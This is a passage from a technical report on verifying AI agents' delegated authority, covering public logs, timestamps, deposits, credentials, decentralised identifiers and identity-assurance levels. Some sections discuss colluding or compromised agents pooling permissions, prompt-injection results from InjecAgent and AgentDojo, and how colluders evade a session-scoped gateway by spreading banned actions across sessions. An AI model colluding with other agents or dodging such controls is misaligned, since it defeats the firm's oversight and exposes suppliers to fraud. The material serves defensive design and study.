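Such a log typically hashes its entries, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single value, the root, remains. Changing or deleting an old entry would change the root, so anyone who saved an earlier root can detect the change. To prove that one delegation is among a million entries, the log needs to supply only about 20 hashes. A dishonest operator could still show the supplier one version of the log and the firm another, so users have to compare the roots they receive.

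A log exposes the accountant's false mandate if someone who knows the truth monitors the log. The firm could look for any credential that purports to grant authority over its money and dispute this one the same day. If the goods have already shipped, the supplier at least learns which accountant lied.

A log is much weaker against the sham issuers, because no real firm exists to complain. The supplier might notice that all four keys first appeared on the same afternoon, but a patient fraudster could register them months apart.

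Firms may not want competitors to read their delegations, so they could log only the hashes. The log would still prove that a particular delegation existed, but a firm could no longer search it for mandates issued in its name.

### Trusted timestamps

An auditor can catch backdating with a trusted timestamp, a signed statement by someone outside the group that a certain hash existed at a certain time. It can set a limit in either direction:

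- A timestamp on the finished delegation proves that the delegation existed by then.
- A timestamp inside the text that the director signs proves that she signed after it.

The auditor could therefore reject any delegation that wasn't timestamped before Monday's order. A missing or late timestamp doesn't prove fraud, since the director may have signed on time and registered the delegation late. But if a delegation dated Monday contains a timestamp from Friday, she must have backdated it.

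Mozilla caught the certificate issuer WoSign backdating certificates. Browsers had begun to reject certificates that used SHA-1, an outdated hash function, if they were dated 1 January 2016 or later, but the issuer chooses that date. Mozilla found 62 WoSign certificates dated 20 December 2015, a Sunday, with times spread over all 24 hours, although staff normally approved certificates of this type during working hours.

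Six of the 62 certificates contained timestamps from public certificate logs that were 10 to 28 days later than the certificates' own dates. The gap was no more than 51 hours in any other WoSign certificate with such timestamps. The timestamps were part of the signed text, so WoSign must have signed the six certificates after those times. For the other 56, Mozilla had only circumstantial evidence of backdating.

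WoSign at first blamed delays and a software bug for the six certificates. It later admitted to backdating 64 certificates, some deliberately and some because bugs triggered the same process. They included certificates that StartCom issued for Tyro, an Australian payment processor. One appeared in a public log the day after Tyro's old certificate expired, but was dated almost six months earlier.

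Firefox then stopped trusting new certificates from both companies. Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* describes the backdating as the most serious of WoSign's failures. Either company could have evaded the block by backdating more certificates, so Mozilla warned that it would withdraw its remaining trust in them if there was any further backdating.

Timestamps don't prevent fraud by people who plan ahead. A director could register one delegation for €500 and another for €5,000 every morning, and later produce whichever she needs. An auditor would notice only if the log showed how many delegations she had made. Timestamps also can't expose a lie that the accountant tells on time.

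### Deposits and caps on losses

The supplier could accept endorsements only from issuers that have left a deposit, which they lose if they endorse a false mandate. Suppose k issuers each deposit D, and the chance that someone proves the fraud is p. Together they expect to lose

```
expected loss = p · k · D
```

If three issuers collude and there is a one-in-four chance of proving it, a €480 fraud is unprofitable once each issuer's deposit exceeds €640. If they can repeat the fraud 20 times before anyone notices, each deposit has to exceed €12,800. An honest trade association might well decide that endorsing a small firm isn't worth tying up that much money.

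Deposits deter the accountant and the sham issuers because each has money to lose. But an arbiter has to decide whether a mandate was false, which may depend on board minutes or company law. A corrupt arbiter can join the scheme, and a dishonest supplier could claim fraud to take an honest issuer's deposit.

Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, propose limiting the loss instead. Each agent sets how much it is willing to risk on each agent it trusts. An agent can pay a stranger only if a path of these limits, with enough unused capacity, leads from the payer to the stranger. The protocol reserves this capacity during the transaction, then releases it if the payer is satisfied or permanently deducts it if the payer reports a problem.

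In one example, honest agents extend two limits of 10 each to a fraudster with several identities. His identities can extend limits of 1,000 to one another, but the honest agents never have more than 20 at risk with him at one time. Actual losses stayed within the cap in tests with up to 10,000 false identities. Authorising a common payment cost about $0.04 to $0.21.

The system depends on an initial set of agents that Zhang and colleagues assume to be honest. It is also designed to protect clients that pay strangers, whereas the supplier receives an order. A supplier that ships before payment could set a similar limit on each new customer's unpaid orders, which would reduce its losses from a false mandate but wouldn't help it recognise one.

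### Agents that pool permissions

These measures do little about S and Q, which have exactly the permissions the firm gave them. The usual defence is separation of duty, an old rule that a sensitive task must involve more than one person.

*AuthorityLens* (2026) explains that adding agents doesn't by itself force an attacker to control more than one. If three agents can each approve suppliers and pay them, the attacker needs only one of the three, but he needs two if one agent can only approve suppliers and another can only pay them.

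A firm can check for dangerous combinations of agents before it deploys them. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) defines a test that flags two agents if one can influence the other and their separate permissions together allow something the firm wanted to prevent. The test shows where collusion is possible but can't detect whether it has occurred.

A firm can also check the combined result when an agent tries to use it. In an example from *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), one agent contributes "12", another contributes "34", and a third joins them into the access code 1234. The policy applies to the complete code, so the system checks whether the agent may send it to that recipient.

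### The design of "Bounded Agents"

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes a system that bans combinations of actions across a whole session, meaning everything a chain of agents does for one task. Each agent's scope includes a list of action pairs that may not both occur. When one agent delegates to another, the system combines the delegating agent's scope (1) with the limits of the recipient's role (2):

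```
new scope = ( resources1 ∩ resources2,
              actions1 ∩ actions2,
              data1 ∩ data2,
              bans1 ∪ bans2 )
```

As in SPKI, ∩ means the overlap between permissions, while ∪ combines the bans from both sides. No link in the chain can therefore add permissions or lift bans.

A gateway outside the language models checks every request against the session's history. If the firm bans adding a supplier and paying a supplier in the same session, the gateway refuses Q's payment after S adds the fraudster's company, even though S and Q are different agents.

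Muruaga proves that no sequence of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome if every such outcome requires at least one banned pair of actions. The gateway has the first action of a pair on record and refuses the second, regardless of their order. The proof assumes that the list of banned pairs is complete and doesn't change during the session, and that the gateway handles requests one at a time.

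Only a task description written before the session starts can lift a ban on a pair of actions, and it must explicitly authorise both. This is useful for legitimate work, but a colluding director could use it too. Such a description can't lift bans on longer sequences.

### Test results and what colluders can still do

Muruaga tested the system on public collections of attacks against agents, including InjecAgent and AgentDojo. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

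| Attack | Without the system | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft, InjecAgent (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| Direct harm, InjecAgent (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |
| Data theft and unauthorised transfers, AgentDojo | 75–100% | 0% |
| Deleting things, AgentDojo | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records, AgentDojo | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The bans on combinations of actions account for most of the protection against theft. The reductions in the last two rows come from a separate check of whether an action fits the declared task. Most of the direct harm in InjecAgent gets past the bans because it takes only one permitted action.

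The results also depend heavily on the list. When Muruaga removed a single pair from it, data theft in InjecAgent rose from 0% to 39.9%. The protection also reduced how often agents completed the user's task in AgentDojo, by 13.9 percentage points under the strictest settings and by 8.6 points when the test simulated a human who could approve risky actions.

None of these attacks comes from two agents that deliberately cooperate. In the AgentDojo security test, Muruaga inserted the attacker's request after an agent's first legitimate action. A separate set of 99 delegation scenarios included combinations spread over several agents, and all 99 gave the expected result. The design mainly covers the case of one compromised party. Muruaga argues that the bans also hold within a session even if several parties are compromised, which follows from the proof because the gateway records everyone's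 actions together. He designed the delegation scenarios himself, and all the tests are synthetic.

Colluders can get around the bans by waiting. In one of Muruaga's tests, an attacker read data in one session and sent it out in another, and the gateway allowed this because it keeps a separate history for each session. S could likewise add the fraudster's company on Monday, and Q could pay it on Tuesday. Banning the pair permanently would stop the firm from ever paying a new supplier, so it would do better to have a person check each new supplier before the first payment. Agents at two different firms might also use separate gateways, and neither gateway would have a record of the whole combination.

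### Documented cases and threat models

WoSign and StartCom are a documented case of backdating and hidden common ownership among issuers, but people made those decisions, and the certificates identified websites. The ERC-8004 ratings involve AI agents, but the evidence of coordination concerns the accounts that rated them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per person. Running many agents isn't fraud, but a service that treated each agent as independent would greatly overcount the independent parties.

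There is no publicly documented case of AI agents colluding to present a false delegation chain, in any of the four forms. The agent examples here are threat models, laboratory tests or illustrations. The lack of documented cases isn't strong evidence that such collusion is rare, because few services check delegation chains yet, and successful collusion would leave only valid signatures in their records.

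## What verifiable credentials and decentralised identifiers prove about an issuer

The supplier can't rely on a chain until it knows whose key K0 is, even if the chain's links all fit together. Proposals for AI agents usually combine verifiable credentials (signed sets of claims) with decentralised identifiers (DIDs). A DID resolves to public keys by a published method and needs no central registrar. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes the specifications for both.

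W3C (2022) announced version 1.0 of decentralised identifiers (DIDs) as a web standard in July 2022. Version 2.0 of the verifiable credentials model followed in May 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C Standard*. Together, they let the supplier trace a signature to a key and the key to an identifier. The supplier still has to find out whether the identifier belongs to the firm and whether the director may spend €10,000.

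### The parts of a credential

Suppose the firm issues P's mandate as a verifiable credential. In simplified form, P might receive this:

```
{
  "type": "PurchasingMandate",
  "issuer": "did:web:firm.example",
  "validFrom": "2026-10-05T08:00:00Z",
  "validUntil": "2026-10-05T18:00:00Z",
  "credentialSubject": {
    "id": "did:key:(K1)",
    "mayOrderUpTo": "10000 EUR" },
  "credentialStatus": { "list": 3, "position": 94567 },
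  "proof": {
    "verificationMethod": "did:web:firm.example#key-1",
    "proofPurpose": "assertionMethod",
    "proofValue": "(signature)" }
}
```

The "issuer" field identifies the firm, and "credentialSubject" contains P's identifier and the claim about P. The "proof" field contains the signature and the address of the key used to make it.

*Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2024), a late draft of the standard, requires every credential to have an issuer, a subject and some form of proof. The dates and the status are optional, but a mandate without dates would never expire, and without a status field the supplier would have nowhere to look up whether the firm had revoked it.

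The status field here points to position 94,567 in a string of ones and zeros that the firm signs and publishes. A one there means the firm has revoked the mandate. The supplier downloads the whole string, which covers at least 131,072 credentials, so the firm can't tell which mandate the supplier is checking.

Issuers choose their own claims. The firm and the supplier therefore have to agree on what "mayOrderUpTo" means, and whether it includes VAT.

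P has to prove possession of the private key that matches K1 as well as show the mandate. Showing the mandate doesn't prove that somebody is P, because a credential's holder may not be its subject, as when a parent keeps a child's credentials.

### From an identifier to a public key

The identifier did:web:firm.example has three parts: "did" marks the kind of identifier, "web" is the method, and "firm.example" picks out the firm within that method. The method defines how to create, look up, change and deactivate an identifier. Software called a resolver follows these rules and returns a DID document. The firm's might contain:

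```
{
  "id": "did:web:firm.example",
  "verificationMethod": [{
    "id": "did:web:firm.example#key-1",
    "controller": "did:web:firm.example",
    "publicKeyMultibase": "(K0)" }],
  "assertionMethod": ["did:web:firm.example#key-1"]
}
```

The "assertionMethod" list contains the keys the firm may use to sign credentials. Login keys go on a separate list, so someone who steals one can't use it to issue mandates.

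A DID's subject is whoever it identifies, and its controller is whoever can change its document. Sporny, Longley and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.1*, note that these may be different parties and that the controller decides whom the DID identifies. At a small firm, the person who can change the document may be a contractor who looks after the website. He could replace K0 with his own key without asking the director.

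Some DID methods also allow the subject to change. The firm could create a DID for "the current purchasing director" and replace the key when she leaves. The supplier would keep the same identifier, but it would have to fetch the DID document again to notice that someone else now holds the role.

### Verifying the firm's mandate to P

Q forwards the mandate with its €480 order. The supplier checks it in eight steps:

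1. The key's address in the proof belongs to the identifier in the issuer field. Both begin with did:web:firm.example.
2. The supplier resolves this identifier and gets the DID document.
3. The document's own "id" is did:web:firm.example.
4. The document contains key-1, and the key's full address and controller match.
5. The document lists key-1 under "assertionMethod".
6. K0, the public key stored there, verifies the signature on the mandate.
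7. The order arrives between 08:00 and 18:00.
8. The firm's status list has a zero at position 94,567.

The supplier now has K1 from the mandate and can check P's delegation to S, and S's to Q, as in any linked chain.

W3C's *Controlled Identifiers v1.0* sets the rules for fetching and inspecting the document. The document must list the key, and the key's record must point back to the document. A service that skips these checks may accept an attacker's claim to control somebody else's key.

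The comparison with the issuer field is easy to forget because the W3C procedure starts from the key's address in the proof and doesn't use that field. A fraudster could write the firm's identifier as the issuer and point the proof to a key in his own DID document. The forged mandate would then pass both the key lookup and the signature check.

In one example in the credential draft, the issuer is a DID, but the key's address belongs to an unrelated university. The examples aren't binding, but developers copy them. A firm may legitimately keep its keys at another address, so the safe general rule is to require that the issuer's own document list the key.

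Under the credential standard, a credential is verified when it passes all eight steps. Sporny and colleagues distinguish this from validation, in which the supplier applies its own business rules to decide whether to rely on the claims. They state that a verifiable credential can contain false claims, and they leave validation methods outside the standard.

### What anchors the identifier

How much the second step proves depends on the DID method. In a paper on delegation grants, Saavedra Martinez observes that methods such as did:web, did:ion and did:ebsi rely on different trust anchors and governance. Sporny and colleagues add that no central authority decides which specification belongs to which method name, so the supplier also has to choose a resolver that implements the method correctly.

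The simplest method is did:key, in which the identifier is an encoding of the public key. The resolver computes the document from the identifier without contacting anyone. Nobody can substitute a key, because a different key produces a different identifier. For the same reason, a controller whose key is lost or stolen has to start again with a new identifier. This method suits P, which may exist for only an afternoon, but it suits the firm badly because every supplier would have to learn a new identifier whenever its key changed.

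With ledger-based methods, the controller records its keys on a blockchain or similar shared database, such as Ethereum for did:ethr or Bitcoin for did:ion. The computers that maintain the ledger, or the software that interprets it, accept a change only if it is signed with a key already authorised to make it. The contractor who runs the firm's website therefore can't replace K0. A thief with the right key can, and so can the ledger's operators if enough of them cooperate, which is much easier on a ledger run by five companies than on Bitcoin. A supplier that uses someone else's resolver instead of reading the ledger itself must also trust the resolver's operator.

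Recovery depends on what the controller set up beforehand. Some methods let the controller register a second key for emergencies. If it loses every key that can make changes, it loses control of the identifier.

Other methods publish a signed history of the keys. did:webvh, for example, stores a log on a website, with each entry roughly of this form:

```
entry(n) = [ hash(entry(n−1)), current keys, hash(next key) ]
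```

The identifier contains a hash that depends on the log's first entry, and every entry needs a signature from a key that the log authorises. The log can also include a hash of the next key. If it does and the firm keeps that key offline, someone who steals the current key can't replace it with their own, because their key won't match the hash. They can still sign mandates with the stolen key until the firm moves to the next one.

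The website's host can delete the log or withhold its latest entries, but it can't add a valid new entry. As with other public logs, the controller could show different versions to different people, though this is harder if outside witnesses co-sign each entry.

| Method | Who could substitute a key | How to replace a lost key | What the supplier learns about the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| did:key | Nobody | Create a new identifier | It has the private key |
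| did:web | Anyone who controls the web server or the domain name; anyone who obtains a false certificate and intercepts the connection | Upload a new document | It controls the domain name |
| Ledger-based | A thief with a key that may make changes; enough of the ledger's operators; a dishonest resolver | Use a recovery key, if one exists | Its history on the ledger, but usually not who it is |
| Signed key history | A thief with the keys that may make changes | Use the next key, if the log contains its hash | Each new set of keys had approval from the one before |

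Old versions of the firm's document also matter after a dispute. If the firm removes K0 when the director leaves, an auditor who checks her old mandate a month later needs the version from the day she signed to verify it. A ledger or a signed log can supply that version, but did:web supplies only the current file, so the firm or the supplier has to keep a copy.

Under every method, a thief may hold a copy of the key while the rightful controller still uses the original. Sporny and colleagues write that nobody can detect this from the cryptography alone.

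### How did:web depends on the domain name

did:web is the easiest method for a firm that already has a website, because it only has to upload a file. To resolve did:web:firm.example, the supplier's software looks up firm.example in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into network addresses. It then connects to the server at that address, checks that a certificate authority has certified the server's key for this name, and downloads the file.

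As with the identity documents in *AIP*, a supplier that has never seen K0 before has only the domain to go by. Several people could therefore replace K0 with their own key:

- Someone who can change files on the web server, such as the hosting company or a hacker.
- Someone who takes over the firm's account with its domain registrar. He can direct visitors to his own server and get a genuine certificate for it, because certificate authorities issue basic certificates to anyone who demonstrates control of the name.
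- Someone who obtains a false certificate from a careless or dishonest authority and can also intercept the supplier's connection.
- Someone who registers the name after the firm forgets to renew it.

did:web is thus no more secure than the weakest of the server, the registrar account and the certificate authorities. Public certificate logs may reveal a false certificate if the firm watches them, but a hacker who edits the file on the firm's own server doesn't need one.

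Proof that the issuer controls the firm's domain may be good enough. The firm's email and web shop depend on the same domain, so a supplier that accepts €480 orders by email already takes the risk of relying on it. People can also recognise a domain name, unlike the random characters of a did:key, but they often don't check it carefully. A fraudster who registers firm-orders.example can publish a valid DID document there, which proves to the supplier only that he controls that domain.

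### Four separate claims

When software reports that the mandate is "verified", the supplier may take this to mean any of four things:

| Claim | What the supplier relies on | How it can be false |
|---|---|---|
| K0 signed this mandate | The signature check | Practically impossible, if the software works |
| The controller of did:web:firm.example holds K0 | The DID document | A hacker has replaced the document |
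| The controller is this particular firm | Somebody else's word | A fraudster has registered a similar name |
| The director may grant €10,000 on the firm's behalf | Company law, the firm's own rules, and somebody's word about both | She has left, or needs a second signature |

The credential proves the claim about the signature, and the DID proves the claim about the controller, to the extent that the DID method can be trusted. Neither contains evidence of the firm's legal identity or the director's powers. The DID draft by Sporny and colleagues excludes from its scope the problem of reliably matching a DID to a name people recognise.

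The claims fail independently. If the fraudster at firm-orders.example signs a mandate with K0, he does hold that key, but he isn't the firm. If the real director signs alone when the firm requires two signatures, the supplier is dealing with the right firm, but the mandate may not bind it. A supplier that checks only whether the credential is valid gets the same result in both cases.

Vendors and standards groups often conflate verifying a signature or key with verifying who holds it. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) promotes a framework for agents that can verify identity and delegation across organisations "without requiring prior coordination between parties". Signatures and keys can be verified this way, but a supplier can verify who a buyer is only if it already trusts somebody who has checked the buyer, such as a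 bank that carried out identity proofing. Even if the buyer and supplier have never coordinated with each other, both have had to coordinate with the bank.

### Why another credential doesn't settle it

The firm can answer the question about its identity with a second credential. Suppose the local chamber of commerce signs a credential stating that did:web:firm.example belongs to a company with a given registration number. The supplier runs the same eight steps on it and finds that the chamber's key, Kc, signed it. But it now has to ask whether Kc really belongs to the chamber, and whether the chamber may vouch for companies. A ministry could sign a credential for the chamber with its own key, Km:

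```
K0 ← statement by Kc ← statement by Km ← ...
```

Each arrow is another signature, whose signer must also be verified. The sequence can go on forever, go round in a circle, or stop. An endless sequence can never be fully checked, and the sham issuers built a circle by endorsing one another. The sequence therefore has to stop at a key that the supplier accepts without a further credential.

In Saavedra Martinez's formal model, the verification function takes the credentials, the proof of control, the chain of delegations, the revocation status, and a policy. The trust anchors are in the policy, which the verifier sets. Even if the other four inputs are flawless, the result still depends on whom the verifier has chosen to trust.

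The supplier also has to limit what it trusts each anchor for. A chamber of commerce may reliably confirm that a company exists but know nothing about its spending rules. If the supplier marks the chamber simply as "trusted", it may accept the chamber's credential about the director's €10,000 limit, which the chamber cannot check.

### Where the supplier can stop

The supplier can keep its own list of customers' keys. When the firm opens an account, one of the supplier's employees calls the firm on a number from an independent source, reads out a hash of K0 and saves the key. The same call can establish the director's limit. For a supplier with 40 regular customers, this is probably the best method, and it needs neither credentials nor DIDs. It doesn't work for strangers who order once, and the supplier has to update the list when a customer changes its key.

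A trust registry is a list of issuers and the kinds of credential each may issue, maintained by an industry body or a government for many verifiers to use. For example, a supplier can ask whether a chamber of commerce is listed as an issuer of company registrations, and get a signed yes or no. SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), a submission to the US standards institute NIST from a company that sells credential software, includes such registries in what agents need to work across organisations. It also argues that an agent's authority should derive from a person or organisation with legal standing.

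Browsers already rely on lists of trusted issuers. When Mozilla stopped trusting new certificates from WoSign, the decision protected every Firefox user, including those who had never heard of WoSign. An issuer listed in error would be trusted just as widely, so a registry needs published rules for admitting and removing issuers, and someone with a reason to enforce them.

Official trusted lists give the entries legal weight. Each EU member state publishes a signed list of companies that it has approved to provide services such as qualified electronic seals, which identify an organisation as the source of a document. The European Commission signs a list of these lists and announces its own signing certificates in the EU's Official Journal. For a European supplier, the sequence of signatures therefore ends in a government gazette. A qualified seal on the mandate would give good evidence of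 which company sealed it. The seal wouldn't prove that the employee who applied it had permission to. (Some credentials, such as the vLEI, also state a person's role in the organisation.)

OpenID Federation suits groups of organisations that have no single list. Each organisation publishes a statement about itself, and a body above it signs a second statement containing the organisation's keys. In the purchase, a national trade federation might sign the chamber's key, and the chamber might sign the firm's. The supplier collects these statements and checks them one by one until it reaches a trust anchor it already accepts, which here is the trade federation.

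The structure resembles a delegation chain, but these statements pass on recognition instead of authority to spend. A superior body can restrict what its members may claim about themselves, much as P restricts S. The supplier needs to store only the federation's key, which makes that key a target for thieves, who could use it to admit any firm they invent.

All four arrangements work with ordinary certificates as well as with DIDs. They differ mainly in who does the checking and who bears the loss when a check is wrong. Most verify only the firm's identity, so to confirm the director's limit, the supplier usually has to ask the firm itself, or a bank or register that records who may sign.

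### The case for decentralised identifiers

The best argument for DIDs is that agents are numerous and short-lived. Ramil and colleagues argue that a central registrar can't serve agents that people copy, modify and retire at machine speed, on platforms that don't trust one another. P can create a did:key identifier in milliseconds without asking anybody.

They go further and claim that only self-certifying DIDs can give every agent a unique identifier in such a setting. This claim is too strong, since a firm can create as many identifiers as it likes under its own domain name. Their threat model assumes that an attacker can register valid DIDs at negligible cost, so having a DID, like having a key, is no sign of good faith.

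Credentials can also reduce repeated registration. *Cross-Domain AuthZ Information sharing for Agents* (Diaconu, Yannuzzi and colleagues, 2026), an Internet-Draft from August, describes a manufacturer whose agent checks stock at many suppliers. With OAuth's automatic registration of new programs, the agent has to register separately with each supplier's authorization server. The agent could instead carry a signed credential that each supplier verifies when the agent connects.

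Finally, credentials can reduce what the supplier learns. The linked chain in the purchase shows the supplier that the director authorised €10,000, but with a suitable cryptographic proof, the firm's agent could show that it may spend €480 without disclosing the limit. Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026) describes this as an aim of Indicio, which sells decentralised identity systems. The supplier would also need proof that each delegation stays within the previous one, which makes the scheme more complicated than hiding a single number.

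### The case for certificates and OAuth

Certificates and OAuth already work almost everywhere, which is why South and colleagues chose to extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. They argue that delegation to an agent needn't differ much from letting a calendar app read one's appointments. Certificate authorities also have auditors, public logs and browser makers who can expel them, and some certificates include an organisation's verified name as well as its domain. A new DID method starts without this adoption, oversight or name verification.

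The Trust Over IP industry group expects certificates, DIDs and DNS to coexist, and its *High Assurance Verifiable Identifiers (HAVID) Bridging Specification* treats them as complementary. Certificates bind keys to domain names under the rules for certificate authorities, DIDs let their controllers manage keys directly, and DNS supplies names that people recognise.

For a firm with a website, did:web can differ little from a draft OAuth method in which a program identifies itself by a web address and the server downloads the program's details and keys from there. An attacker who takes over the firm's domain can replace the keys equally easily under either method. When the difference is small, the choice depends on which software the firm and its suppliers already run.

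Diaconu and colleagues start from this OAuth method and add a verifiable credential to the downloaded file. They rate four approaches against six requirements, and theirs is the only one to meet all six. The ratings deserve some caution because the researchers mark automatic OAuth registration down for not supporting updates or deletion, although a companion specification, RFC 7592, defines both. Some of them also work for companies with products in this field, including Skyfire, which provides identity credentials for agents.

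A more serious problem is that, in the diagram, the authorization server downloads both the credential and the keys for verifying it from an address the agent supplies. A fraudster can publish both. If the server takes the issuer's key from that address, the credential proves only that whoever runs the address signed a claim about themselves. To verify that an independent issuer signed the credential, the server has to get that issuer's key from somewhere else, such as a trust registry.

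The DID standards are also less settled than the 2022 announcement suggests. In April 2026, Sabadello and Zagidulin were still working on the common rules for resolvers (*Decentralized Identifier Resolution (DID Resolution) v0.3*). Version 1.1 of DIDs can't become a final standard until those rules have passed their own tests. W3C has also published a first draft of version 2.1 of the verifiable credentials standard (*First Public Working Draft*).

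SpruceID complains that OAuth often requires a person to approve each new connection, and that OAuth and related standards don't fully cover delegation chains or offline checks. It asked NIST to build a demonstration that compares OAuth-based delegation with credentials on scalability, security and running costs. Such a comparison would be more useful than the existing ones, which come largely from people who sell or design one of the options.

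On the arguments so far, DIDs and credentials are worth adopting where agents deal with many organisations that have no prior relationship, or where a verifier has to work offline. Inside one firm, or between a supplier and its regular customers, OAuth and certificates are enough and require less new software. The supplier has to choose a trust anchor whichever it uses.

### Which agent systems are in use

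DIDs and credentials have real users, but few of them are agents.

| System | What it does | Stage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Indicio Proven | Issues and verifies credentials for people and businesses at airlines, airports and financial institutions | Deployed, but not for agents |
| Indicio's check of travel credentials | Software verifies a person's credential before giving access to a language model | Demonstrated |
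| Indicio's agent-to-agent authentication and delegation | Agents identify each other and check each other's authority | Planned |
| Multi-agent system at the Technical University of Berlin | Agents use DIDs and credentials across organisations | Research prototype |
| KYA-OS | Gives agents identities and expresses delegations as credentials | Demonstrations and prototypes |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Records a buyer's approval as signed mandates | Published protocol; extent of live use unclear |

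Biometric Update, the source for the entries on Indicio and Berlin, also reports that DataDome, which sells bot protection, got fake agent identities past about 80% of the websites it tested. Most of those sites evidently weren't checking any kind of agent credential.

KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System) began as a framework for MCP. The identity company Vouched donated it to the Decentralized Identity Foundation in March 2026, and the foundation renamed it in April because it now covers other agent protocols. It has three levels. The lowest uses existing logins and tokens, so a firm can adopt it without DIDs. The middle level adds DIDs, revocation and delegation by credential. The highest adds permanent audit records and management of an agent's identity throughout its life. A firm that announces support for KYA-OS may mean only that its agents use ordinary OAuth-style tokens, so the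 supplier should ask which level it has reached.

In the demonstrations, agents complete purchases while the merchant checks which agent is acting, who the buyer is and what the buyer has permitted. The foundation reports no commercial deployment.

Google announced AP2 in September 2025. As first published, it uses three signed records:

- A cart mandate shows that the user approved particular goods at a particular price. The director would sign one for a €480 drill.
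- An intent mandate covers purchases while the user is away. She might allow P to buy any suitable drill for under €500 by Friday.
- A payment mandate tells the card network and the bank that an agent took part, and whether the user was present.

A signed mandate helps in a dispute because the bank can compare what the user approved with what the agent bought. Indicio plans a similar system. The user's key would stay on her phone, and the mandate would tie together the amount, the seller and the transaction so that nobody could reuse it.

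Payments avoid much of the difficulty over identity. The buyer's bank can vouch for her identity, which it checked when she opened the account, and for her right to spend the money in it, up to the balance or credit limit. The seller already trusts the card network to pay. In the short term, AP2's first version also ended its chain of signatures with manually maintained lists of accepted participants.

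The supplier has less help if it ships the drill against an invoice. No bank has approved the payment, and even if the mandate is perfectly signed, the supplier must find out for itself whether the firm exists and whether the director has the authority to commit the firm.

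## Identity assurance levels for people

The supplier relies on somebody having checked who the director is, whichever trust anchor it chooses. Identity proofing is the check that an applicant is the real person or organisation they claim to be. An assurance level is a defined grade of confidence in that check, which lets the supplier rely on someone else's check without asking exactly how they examined the director's passport.

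Suppose the director applies to an identity provider, a company that verifies people's identities and gives them a way to log in and sign online. If she passes the check, the provider signs a credential linking her name to K0. If an impostor passes the check as her, the provider signs a credential linking her name to his key.

### The three tasks of identity proofing

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63A; Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) divides identity proofing into three tasks. It is the volume on proofing in a set that NIST, the US standards institute, publishes for government services. Private firms may use it voluntarily. The current, fourth revision dates from July 2025.

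The first task, resolution, is to determine which person is meant. Several people may share the director's name, so the provider also collects details such as her date of birth and an address. It must collect a government identifier, such as a passport number, but should collect only what it needs to distinguish her from everyone else it serves.

In validation, the provider checks that the applicant's evidence is genuine and her details are correct. It can read the chip in her passport and verify the issuing state's digital signature, or examine the holograms and printing. It checks her details against a reliable record.

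Verification establishes that the applicant is the person the passport belongs to. The provider can compare her face with the passport photo. For some kinds of evidence, it can instead send a code to an address it has validated and ask her to return the code.

Validation and verification stop different frauds. If a fraudster prints a passport with the director's details and his own photo, his face will match the photo, so validation has to detect the forgery. If he steals her real passport, it will pass validation, and only verification can catch him. A mistake in resolution can attach her records to someone with the same name, even without fraud.

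If the director passes all three, the provider opens an account for her, links a key or another login method to it, and sends a notice to a validated address. The notice explains how to dispute the check. If an impostor has enrolled in her name, she may first learn of it from this notice.

Temoshok and colleagues leave decisions about entitlement out of scope, so even a flawless check wouldn't settle whether the director may spend €10,000.

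### The three NIST levels

NIST grades the evidence as well as the check:

- Fair evidence comes from an issuer that followed formal procedures to confirm the person's identity, such as a bank or a mobile phone company.
- Strong evidence also includes a face image or another biometric (a measurable bodily trait), and its issuer is subject to regular public or regulatory oversight.
- Superior evidence adds data that the issuer has signed digitally, and the issuer must have enrolled the person in an attended session. An electronic passport can qualify.

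A provider may do no identity proofing, which puts an account below the lowest level. The ordinary email account that South and colleagues accept as a delegator's identity would usually fall here, since nobody has to connect a mailbox to a real person.

Identity Assurance Level 1 (IAL1) requires one piece of evidence of any of these grades. The director could apply from home, with nobody from the provider attending, and prove the evidence is hers by returning a code sent to her phone. Comparing her face with a photo on the evidence is optional. This level is meant to stop automated mass enrolment, invented identities and fraudsters who have only somebody's leaked personal data.

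IAL2 requires one superior piece of evidence, two strong ones, or a strong and a fair one. The director can still apply from home, but in a remote check the provider has to verify that every piece belongs to her. It can do this in three ways:

- Software compares her face or another biometric with the evidence.
- She proves control of a digital credential or account, for instance by unlocking an identity wallet on her phone.
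- A person compares her face with the photo, or she returns a code that the provider has posted to her.

IAL2 is meant to resist mass and targeted attacks, basic forgery, stolen evidence and simple deception. Temoshok and colleagues warn that family members and close associates can intercept a code sent by post. At a small firm, an assistant who opens the director's mail could do so. The provider has to record whether it used a posted code, and the supplier could ask about this before accepting an IAL2 credential.

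IAL3 requires the same evidence as IAL2, but the director has to appear at a place the provider controls. A trained employee attends, either in the room or by video through the provider's own kiosk. The provider also collects and keeps a biometric sample. This level is meant to resist advanced forgery, theft and deception, and to prevent repudiation, in which someone later denies having enrolled.

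The stored sample could help the supplier if the director claimed that an impostor had registered K0. It wouldn't show who used K0 to sign P's delegation six months later.

### The EU levels and the ETSI standard

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1502* defines three assurance levels for electronic identification (eID): low, substantial and high. An eID can be an identity card or app that people use to log in to online services across the EU. The levels mainly apply to eIDs in schemes that a member state has formally notified. An eID from outside these schemes can still be the basis for issuing a new one if a conformity assessment body confirms that it meets the substantial or high level.

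At level low, the provider may assume that the director has evidence recognised by the member state, that the evidence is genuine, and that she is the person she claims to be. The claimed identity must, however, exist according to an authoritative source.

The substantial level replaces some of these assumptions with checks. On the most direct route, the provider verifies that the applicant has the evidence, and either checks that it is genuine or confirms with an authoritative source that it exists and relates to a real person. The provider must also guard against the use of lost, stolen, suspended, revoked or expired documents. It may skip these checks if the applicant already has a suitable eID or has passed an equivalent procedure elsewhere.

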